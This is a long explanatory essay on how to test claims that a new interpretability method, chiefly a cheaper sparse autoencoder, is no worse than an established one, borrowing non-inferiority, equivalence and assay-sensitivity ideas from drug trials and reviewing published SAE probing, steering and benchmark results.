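# How to Show That a New Interpretability Method Is No Worse Than an Existing One

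## What "no worse" means and how drug trials test it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained machine-learning model computes, or why it gave a particular output. An interpretability method is any procedure that produces such an explanation. Researchers compare methods by scoring them on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Many papers claim only that a new method scores about as well as an established one while being faster or simpler. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) counts "same performance but cheaper" among the ordinary kinds of contribution an engineering paper can make.

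Medical researchers have long tested claims of this form in non-inferiority trials, where they try to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the existing one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of tuberculosis prevention, where investigators might accept a small loss of benefit in return for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. In interpretability, the trade is usually a small loss of quality for a large saving in computation.

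Four kinds of method come up often. *Feature attribution* gives each piece of an input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for how much it contributed to one output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) to test whether they carry information about some property, such as the tense of a sentence. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions, and researchers hope each direction stands for one concept. *Circuit discovery* is the search for a small set of a model's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Most of these methods have some versions that need much more compute than others. For example, an attribution method that removes parts of the input one combination at a time can need thousands of passes through the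 model, while an approximation from gradients needs only a few.

### A claim of parity, and what would make it true

Suppose a research group finds a way to train SAEs with less compute and writes that its method "performs on par with the standard SAE." The standard SAE is the comparator, the established method against which the group tests the new one. The group trained each kind of SAE five times, with a new random seed each time, and scored every one on a benchmark from 0 to 100. (The numbers are invented.) The standard SAEs scored 74, 81, 77, 84 and 79, a mean of 79. The new ones scored 73, 80, 70, 78 and 74, a mean of 75. A t-test on the difference gives p = 0.14, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the group reports "no significant difference" and calls the methods on par.

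"No worse" is most useful when it means that any loss from using the new method is smaller than some amount its users can do without. An experiment can support that claim, though this one does not. "No worse" could also mean that the two methods have exactly the same average score in the long run, but no finite experiment can establish that, and hardly anyone would believe it. Or it could mean only that the test found no significant difference. That is correct here, but it describes the experiment rather than the methods, and a smaller or noisier experiment would have been more likely to give the same result.

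The estimated loss is 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.47, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 9.7 points. This interval uses a multiplier of 2.31 instead of the familiar 1.96 because, with so few runs, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution, as Krishnamachari advises for small samples of roughly normal data. The ten scores are therefore consistent with the cheaper method being anywhere from slightly better than the standard one to almost ten points worse. If the true loss were 4 points, an experiment of this size and spread would reach significance only about 30% of the time. With fifty training runs per method and the same means and spread, the interval would go from about 2.5 to 5.5, and the group would have had to report a significant loss.

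*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an injection procedure, for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

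Even many non-significant results don't show that there is no difference. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack. Only five had statistically significant results, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

The mistake was common in the medical literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* reports a count by Greene and colleagues, who reviewed 88 studies published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the investigators claimed equivalence after a test for superiority was non-significant. Only 23% of the reports used an appropriate test with a boundary fixed beforehand.

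Adding a power calculation to the ordinary test does not make it a reliable way to show that two methods are the same. Under this rule, the methods count as the same if the test finds no significant difference and had at least an 80% chance of detecting an important one. Generic-drug studies used the rule for years, until Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that it can pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one with the same estimate. Suppose differences of up to 20 units are harmless and each study has 10 degrees of freedom. A study that estimates a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes, because 10 is not significantly different from zero and the estimated power is high enough. A study that estimates the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails, because 10 is now significantly different from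 zero, even though this study gives much better evidence that the difference is below 20.

### Turning the hypotheses round

Non-inferiority testing avoids all this by changing which hypothesis the data have to overturn. The standard account is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration to drug companies. Write C for the effect of the active control, which is the established drug in the trial, and T for the effect of the test drug, with larger numbers better. The difference C − T is then the loss from switching to the new drug. The investigators choose a margin M, the largest loss that will still count as "no worse", before they see any results. The hypotheses are:

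- Null: C − T ≥ M. The new drug is worse by M or more.
- Alternative: C − T < M. The new drug is worse by less than M, or is not worse at all.

In an ordinary trial the null hypothesis is "no difference", and an investigator who collects too little data cannot reject it. In a non-inferiority trial the null hypothesis is "worse by at least M", so a small sample no longer helps the claim of parity.

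The choice of M needs separate justification. M cannot exceed the comparator's whole advantage over placebo (M1), and investigators usually set it lower, at the largest loss acceptable in practice (M2). The SAE example assumes that M is 3 points.

The new method counts as non-inferior if the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. The interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so a method whose true loss is M or more has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrongly declared "no worse". In the SAE example, the upper end is 9.7, far above the margin of 3, so the claim fails.

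Some writers, including Schumi and Wittes and European regulators, reverse the difference to T − C. They then check that the lower end of the interval lies above −M, which is the same test.

Non-inferiority testing also works outside medicine, where it can show the conditions under which a claim of parity holds and where it fails. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, ran paired non-inferiority tests between Laya, an open-weight model that chooses among options described in text, and Jev, a commercial model that does the same task. Depending on the domain, a fine-tuned Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to become non-inferior to Jev. On LIAR2, a set of fact-checked statements, no number of labels they tried was enough.

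### Six places an interval can fall

The FDA illustrates the rule with six possible results. The table adapts them to the SAE example, with invented intervals and a margin of 3 points. Positive numbers mean the new method is worse.

| Pattern | Estimated loss (C − T) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 | Non-inferior |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 to 4.5 | Non-inferiority not shown |
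| 3 | 0 | −4 to 4 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 4 | −1 | −2.5 to 0.5 | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
| 5 | −2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Non-inferior and superior |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Non-inferior and significantly worse |

Patterns 1 and 3 both have an estimated loss of zero. If a paper reported only the mean scores, most readers would conclude that the new method was on par with the comparator in both cases. But the data in pattern 3 are also consistent with a loss of 4 points, so they do not show that the new method is no worse. The five-run experiment fits pattern 2 because its estimate favours the comparator and its wide interval includes both zero and the margin.

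In pattern 4, the new method scored one point higher on average. The interval includes zero, so we can't conclude that the new method is better, but we can rule out a loss of 3 points. In pattern 5, the whole interval is below zero, so we can conclude that the new method is better.

In pattern 6, the cheaper method is both worse and non-inferior. It is worse by an ordinary significance test because the whole interval lies above zero, and non-inferior because the whole interval lies below 3. Both verdicts are correct, since a loss can be more than nothing and still less than 3 points. Schumi and Wittes work through such a case with a margin of −3 and an interval from −2.7 to −1.5 (a misprint drops the minus sign from −1.5 where they first give the interval). The vocabulary makes the result sound odd. As they point out, the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", and "inferior" is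 the answer to a different question.

Pattern 6 will become more common as experiments get larger, because even a tiny loss is statistically significant in a large enough experiment. An honest report would say that the new method loses between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and that the paper had set 3 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Calling the methods "on par" would hide a loss that the experiment had established.

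Schumi and Wittes include one more outcome, in which the data show inferiority and do not show non-inferiority. The imagined fifty-run experiment had this outcome because its interval, 2.5 to 5.5, lies above zero and extends past the margin.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The same interval can serve three different claims. They differ only in where it has to lie, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, sets out. With the difference written as a loss, they look like this:

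| Claim | Where the whole 95% interval for C − T must lie | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Below 0 | The new method is better |
| Non-inferiority | Below M | The new method is worse by less than M, or not worse |
| Equivalence | Between −M and M | The methods differ by less than M in either direction |

Equivalence is the right aim when a difference in either direction would be a problem. Makers of generic drugs test for it because a copy fails if it puts either more or less of the drug into the blood than the original does. The nearest case in interpretability is a rewritten or faster implementation of an existing method, where higher scores would suggest that the new code computes something else. Better results from a new method that uses fewer resources would be welcome, so a claim about such a method normally calls for non-inferiority. A method that beats its comparator by more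 than M is non-inferior but not equivalent.

The usual test for equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Schuirmann compared with the power approach in the same article. The null hypothesis is that the true difference lies outside the range from −M to M. It splits into two parts, "the difference is −M or less" and "the difference is M or more", and the procedure tests each part separately. Write D for the estimated difference, SE for its standard error and t for the cut-off that leaves 5% in the upper tail of the t distribution. The procedure declares equivalence only if both of these hold:

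- (D + M) / SE ≥ t
- (M − D) / SE ≥ t

The conditions can be rearranged as D − t·SE ≥ −M and D + t·SE ≤ M. The left-hand sides are the two ends of an ordinary 90% confidence interval around D, which leaves out 5% on each side. Running both tests at the 5% level is therefore the same as checking that the 90% interval fits between −M and M.

Using two tests at 5% each keeps the risk of a false verdict of equivalence at or below 5%. The risks don't add up to 10% because the verdict is false only if the true difference is outside the range, and it can be outside on only one side. Suppose the difference is M or more. The test against M then wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. The other test may well reject too, but a verdict of equivalence requires both to reject, so the overall risk is still at most 5%.

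*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) applies the procedure to a replication of a psychology experiment. The original study found that people who had looked at organic food judged others more harshly. In the replication, the mean rating on a 7-point scale was 5.25 for the 95 people in the control group and 5.22 for the 89 people in the organic-food group. The replicators set the bounds at ±0.384 points, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Both tests are significant, with test statistics of 3.14 and −2.69 and p-values of .001 and .004, so the replication rules out effects larger than the bounds. The 90% interval, from about −0.19 to 0.25, also lies within the bounds.

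TOST also corrects the power approach's error on Schuirmann's own example. With a difference of 10 and bounds of ±20, it finds equivalence in the study with a standard error of 2 but not in the study with a standard error of 6. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) draws the same distinction using heart rates and bounds of ±3 beats per minute. A comparison of two small groups, with p = 0.28 for the difference, is inconclusive, while a larger data set, also without a significant difference, passes both one-sided tests.

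A non-inferiority test is the half of TOST that guards against a loss. At the same 5% level, it also corresponds to a 90% interval, and the systematic review *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* uses this interval, citing the CONSORT reporting standard for trials. Drug regulators usually ask for 95%. In a superiority trial, the traditional two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding the new drug better. The FDA holds non-inferiority trials to the same 2.5% error rate because a wrong conclusion could put an ineffective drug on the market. The European Medicines Agency also asks for 95% intervals in equivalence comparisons, although 90% is customary for generic drugs.

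The choice between a 90% and a 95% confidence interval determines how much risk of error to accept, and it can change whether a method passes. Suppose an experiment with many runs estimates a loss of 1 point with a standard error of 1.1. The upper end of the 90% interval is 2.8, and that of the 95% interval is 3.2. With a margin of 3, the method passes at 90% and fails at 95%. Anyone who claims non-inferiority has to state which level they used, and ought to have chosen it before the results came in.

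When a trial has one main outcome and one dose, the FDA lets investigators who planned a non-inferiority test go on to test for superiority without correcting for multiple tests. The European draft asks them to specify this sequence in advance, even when both tests use the same interval. But the FDA does not accept a claim of non-inferiority if the investigators chose the margin only after the trial failed to show superiority. A group that set out to beat the standard SAE, fell short, and then wrote "on par" would be in the same position.

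### What the comparison cannot supply

A placebo-controlled trial and an active-controlled trial answer different questions. The placebo, a dummy treatment without the active ingredient, shows what happens to patients whom the drug does not help. Any advantage over it is the drug's own effect. The active control is there mainly for ethical reasons: where an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, doctors may not withhold it from half the patients. Investigators then compare the new drug with the existing one and have to work out indirectly how it would have done against the placebo P:

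T − P = (T − C) + (C − P)

The trial measures T − C. It has no placebo group, so researchers must estimate C − P from earlier trials and assume that the old drug still works as well as it did then.

The FDA writes of a successful superiority trial that "the result speaks for itself". If the trial is unbiased and the new drug beats the control, no outside evidence is needed to conclude that the new drug works. A finding of "no worse" does need such evidence, because two drugs can perform alike whether both work or neither does. If the control had no effect in the trial, ruling out even a very small difference between the two drugs gives no evidence that the new one works.

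In the SAE example, the standard SAE might score 52 on some benchmark and the cheaper one 51, with enough training runs that the interval for the loss is 0.5 to 1.5. The cheaper SAE is then non-inferior at a margin of 3. But an SAE with random directions might also have scored 52. This random SAE is a null baseline, a version of the method with the part that is supposed to make it work removed or randomised, and it serves the same purpose as the placebo in a drug trial. If it does score 52, the cheaper SAE may still be worthless despite passing a strict test, and no one could tell this from the scores of the standard and cheaper SAEs alone.

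*Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies* (Senn, 1993) argues that the more similar the treatments' results are in such a trial, the more reason there is to doubt the trial's competence, roughly its ability to find a difference. Exchanging the null and alternative hypotheses protects against too little data but does not remove this doubt. A benchmark that gives every method the same score will produce narrow intervals around zero no matter how many runs are added. Such a benchmark lacks what regulators call assay sensitivity. A trial has assay sensitivity if it would have shown a difference of a given size between a working treatment and a placebo, had it included both.

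The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with three groups (new drug, active control and placebo) the best design scientifically, but concedes that it is often hard to justify ethically. Scoring a randomised SAE harms no patients, so interpretability researchers can measure C − P in the same experiment as T − C instead of taking it from older papers.

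## Choosing the claim, the comparator and the outcome

Developers who claim that a new method is no worse than an existing one also need to show, with measurements, that it brings some other gain. For example, an SAE that scores about as well as the standard one is worth having if it takes less compute. If it took the same compute, needed the same data and was no simpler to use, nobody would have a reason to switch, even if tests had ruled out a loss of 3 points. If a method offers no other gain, its developers should test for superiority.

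### Showing the separate gain

The FDA says a larger M2 may be justified if the new drug has shown an important advantage, for example in safety. Similarly, users of an SAE might accept a 3-point loss for a tenfold reduction in compute, but almost no loss for a 10% reduction.

Savings are easy to overstate because methods need different resources at different stages. Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, but researchers can reuse the SAE for thousands of concepts, whereas probes need labelled examples of every concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 144 labelled examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each. That is under one cent per concept, or less than $140 for 16,000 concepts, so doing without labels would have saved very little money. It would save much more where only a specialist can do the labelling.

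Sometimes the new method's advantage is that its output is easier to understand. An SAE's individual directions, called latents, often come with short descriptions, so a classifier built on a few latents might be easier to inspect than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this helps find faults in data. In a set of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two kinds fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, also responded most to punctuation, so it would have exposed the same fault.

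Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported more success with an SAE in 2025. By examining its latents, they discovered that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, and they were unsure they would have noticed this from linear probes alone. But they could clean the data with the SAE and still use an ordinary probe as the classifier, so getting this benefit doesn't require accepting a worse classifier.

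### Three arms instead of two

Even in medicine, the FDA generally accepts a placebo if patients risk only discomfort, are fully informed and are under no pressure. A null baseline raises no ethical objection and often needs little compute, since an SAE with random directions needs no training. Interpretability researchers can therefore run three arms together, scoring the new method T, the comparator C and the null baseline N on the same tasks.

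The table shows two invented outcomes of such an experiment. In both, the standard SAE scores 79, the one that needs less compute scores 78, and the margin is 3 points. The outcomes differ only in the random SAE's score.

| Comparison | What it tests | Random SAE scores 60 | Random SAE scores 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C − N | Whether the standard SAE beats a random one here | 19 (17.5 to 20.5) | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) |
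| T − N | Whether the cheaper SAE beats a random one | 18 (16.5 to 19.5) | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| C − T | Whether the cheaper SAE loses less than 3 points | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) |

A two-arm study would give only the last row, and we would conclude in both cases that the new SAE succeeded. That conclusion is right when the random SAE scores 60 but unsupported when it scores 77, because the standard SAE then beats the random one by only about 2 points. A margin of 3 points would accept a method with no advantage over the random SAE, so the experiment has not shown that the new SAE beats it.

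The European Medicines Agency recommends comparing the new drug first with placebo and then with the active comparator. The third comparison, between the active comparator and placebo, checks assay sensitivity directly. The comparator should outperform placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. Because the claim requires all three results, testing three hypotheses does not increase the risk of a false claim. TOST needs no correction for the same reason.

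For some illnesses, a third arm may be the only way to get an interpretable result. The FDA notes that even well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to separate an effective drug from placebo, so investigators may learn nothing from a two-arm trial of such a drug. The European draft says that a placebo arm can be necessary when the comparator's effect varies a lot between trials. The same applies to SAEs, because their advantage over other methods depends on the task, how people choose the latents and how strong the alternatives are.

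### The comparator

When several similar drugs have clearly different effects, the FDA suggests that investigators may choose the one with the largest estimated effect as the active control. The equivalent in interpretability is the best method available for the task, whether or not it belongs to the same family as the new one. For a new SAE that needs less compute, the standard SAE is a reasonable comparator if the purpose is to explore a model without knowing in advance what to look for. If the purpose is to classify text, the comparator should be whichever method classifies text best, and several studies have found that other methods do this better than SAEs.

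Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and recorded its activations at the last token. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten settings of each. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those.

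They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, first with only the baselines to choose from and then with SAE probes added. This tested superiority, meaning whether someone who already had the baselines would do better by adding SAE probes. Choosing on validation data matters because the SAE probe with the best test score, out of many, would look good partly by luck.

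With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples and with very unbalanced classes. Average performance did not improve in either case. They also ran tests in which they corrupted some of the training labels or changed the kind of text between training and testing. Validation data would have been misleading in these tests, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe generally did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the test texts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

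The same study shows how much the choice of comparator can matter. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's largest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this kind of probe on 60 of their datasets. It beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. They then added a baseline that could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, but it took the maximum of each raw activation, which works poorly. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared after a serious search for a strong baseline.

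Smith and colleagues found much the same on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting users who ask a chat model for something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUC of about 0.999 on these new prompts. Probes on a single SAE latent fit even the training data poorly, and probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Because of these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still thought SAEs useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

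AxBench extended the comparison to steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers bring in a chosen concept. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four places, two layers in each of two Gemma models. For detection, a method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept, with difficult negatives such as the same word in another sense. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are average scores for some of the methods:

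| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

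Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAEs at both tasks. The bag-of-words classifier counts words without using the model's activations, yet it came within 0.03 of the best detection score. Wu and colleagues included it because text written by a language model has statistical quirks that word counts can pick up. Without this baseline, researchers could easily credit a new detection method with finding something inside the model that was already visible in the text. The steering results don't include a random direction, so it is hard to know how much of the SAE's score of 0.165 reflects the concept it was meant to add.

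Some of the SAE's poor performance came from its labels. An automatic system wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often describes individual words and misses more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each tag to the latents that were active in posts with that tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

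This is an improvement for SAEs, but weak evidence that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the forum tags. They took its score from the AxBench paper, which used different concepts and layers. They did rerun prompting, which also scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, possibly because the tags were simpler. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Their comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods were tested on the same concepts, and SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept. The new procedure also reduces the SAE's advantage of needing less labelled data, since it requires at least 50 tagged posts per label, while LoRA in AxBench used 72 positive examples per concept.

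Other evidence still favours simpler methods for steering. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and re-examined one that tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. They caution that the two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

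A comparison should include the strongest simple method and give it as much tuning, data and access to the input as the new one. Researchers who test against last year's method should also check that it is still the best, because comparators can get weaker from one paper to the next.

### The outcome

A drug trial may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because waiting to see who survives would take years. Surrogate endpoints can mislead. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing two drugs in 1989 because more patients died on them than on placebo, even though the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. If a persuasive biomarker confirms that a new drug and the active control act similarly, the FDA may accept one non-inferiority trial instead of two, but it still expects that trial.

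Interpretability has many surrogates of this kind, usually called proxy metrics, and being no worse on one of them does not mean being no worse at the job. Suppose that each point lost on the proxy costs b points on the real task, and that the new method also loses r points on the task for reasons the proxy doesn't measure. Then:

task loss = b × (proxy loss) + r

If the new method is non-inferior on the proxy, the first term of the loss is less than b × M. When b = 0.5 and the margin M is 3, that term is under 1.5 points. But r could be any size, and we can't estimate it by doing more runs on the proxy.

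In AxBench, methods with nearly equal detection scores differed widely in steering. Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 scored 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938 on detection, with no statistically significant difference between them, but 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543 on steering. A quick check of detection would therefore have been a poor way to choose among them for steering. A direction that separates two sets of texts well does not necessarily change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. Similarly, in the table's two SAE rows, choosing the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering.

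The usual proxy for SAEs is reconstruction, or how closely the SAE's output matches the original activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real models, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which reconstruction improved. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. They may still be better at probing, but an improvement in reconstruction cannot replace a test of it.

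Even on the right task, a comparison can give the wrong answer if the test data are too easy. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the originals. Using the standard SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, which is within almost any margin, but by 0.048 on new kinds, about 27 times as much. People who use a probe to monitor for harmful requests need to know the loss on new kinds of prompt, because they will encounter new jailbreaks.

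The choice of task can also be unfair to a method. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail to beat ordinary probes at DeepMind's task, because nothing guarantees that a classifier built on a few clear concepts will generalise better. Marks would prefer tasks where people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by removing those that reflect a known bias when they have no labelled data to isolate it. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that the large gap counted against SAEs, whereas a result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable.

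Both points are reasonable, but they bear on different claims. DeepMind's result is good evidence against replacing linear probes with SAE probes for monitoring, but much weaker evidence about SAEs as a tool for discovery. To claim that a method is "no worse" for discovery, a group would need to give people each method in turn and count what they find. The comparison should also include simple alternatives. In one of Marks's own examples, removing gender bias from a classifier of biographies, deleting the gendered words from the text also worked well.

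## Checking that the benchmark can tell a working method from a useless one

Even on the right task, a comparison is uninformative if the benchmark lacks assay sensitivity, meaning that good and bad methods get similar scores. For a drug trial without a placebo group, the FDA's standard is that the active control would have beaten a placebo by at least M1, the full advantage it is assumed to have. Since 1985, US regulations have called for companies to assess whether such a trial could have detected a difference.

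The FDA bases a judgement of assay sensitivity on three grounds:

- Earlier trials regularly showed that the control works. Even useful drugs can fail this condition. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after a heart attack, only a small number found a significant benefit.
- The new trial resembles the earlier ones, so the control should work as well as it did then (the constancy assumption). For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to diuretics. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and the FDA doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors still help as much alongside them.
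- The investigators ran the new trial well. If many patients skip their pills, for instance, any two drugs will look more alike.

In interpretability, the first two grounds are often weak, because a new paper may use a model, layer or dataset on which nobody has compared the standard method with a null baseline. But researchers can run that baseline themselves. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) points out that a trial showing one treatment to be better than another has demonstrated its assay sensitivity. Similarly, if the standard SAE clearly beats a random one in the same experiment, the benchmark can detect at least a difference of that size.

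### Noise and insensitivity

A benchmark can fail to separate two methods because it is noisy or because it is insensitive. Noise makes scores vary from run to run, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. An insensitive metric shrinks the measured differences between methods, so non-inferiority becomes easier to show, even for a method that is much worse.

Suppose an SAE that needs less compute is truly 5 points worse than the standard one, and the margin is 3 points. The table shows the results that three invented benchmarks might give.

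| Benchmark | Measured loss | Standard error | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 0.5 | 4 to 6 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Noisy | 5 | 2 | 1.1 to 8.9 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Insensitive | 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | Non-inferior (wrong) |

The insensitive benchmark shows only a fifth of any true difference between methods, perhaps because most of its questions are so easy that every method gets them right. More runs would fix the noisy benchmark, but on the insensitive one they would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A null baseline reveals the problem because the insensitive benchmark also shrinks the gap between that baseline and the comparator. If a random SAE is truly 20 points worse than the standard one, it scores only 4 points worse on this benchmark.

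Some random errors also shrink differences. Suppose that a fraction e of a benchmark's labels are wrong, at random. A classifier with a true accuracy of A then gets a measured accuracy of

(1 − e)A + e(1 − A) = e + (1 − 2e)A

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, every measured difference between classifiers shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a true loss of 5 points is measured as 2.5, which is below the margin of 3. The European Medicines Agency likewise warns that even unsystematic faults in a trial can bias the estimated difference and make a false finding of non-inferiority more likely.

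Investigators also have more incentive to fix some of these faults than others. The FDA observes that a company running a non-inferiority trial has a strong reason to remove errors that add variance, since they could prevent the trial from showing non-inferiority, but less reason to remove errors that hide differences. For example, an assessor who knows that every patient may be getting an active drug might tend to read their blood pressure as normal. Similarly, a language model that rates almost every explanation highly would hide differences between interpretability methods.

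### What the SAE benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence on assay sensitivity in interpretability concerns SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's six general quality measures, using reconstruction as a reference.

| Metric | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variation in the model's activations the SAE reproduces |
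| Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept from only the k latents most related to it, on 5 datasets |
| sae-probes | The same, on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and with better-tuned classifiers |
| Autointerp | Whether a language model can predict when a latent is active from another model's short description of it |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Whether changing some latents changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leaves others alone, such as the language spoken there |
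| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much bias disappears from a classifier trained on skewed data (say, where every doctor is male) after removing the N latents most related to gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | How much more the removal of N latents harms the classifier for one class, such as a profession, than the classifiers for other classes |

None of these directly measures whether the latents correspond to concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against.

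### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers can choose the true features in artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test in which the true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them. The team gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right number to activate at once. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

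When every feature was equally common, a design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another, TopK, recovered 99.9%. The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real data. As mentioned earlier, three designs then explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK explained as much of the variance and recovered 43% of the features, so the four designs would have seemed equally good if compared by explained variance.

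Reconstruction is sometimes more informative than this. On a second artificial dataset, in which features were correlated, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on recovery at the lower of two sparsity settings. TopK's advantage may also be limited to artificial data, because on a real language model TopK beat its random baselines no more clearly than the other designs did.

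### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, the team built three baselines by fixing part of the SAE at random values. An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction.

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights that decide when each latent is active. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
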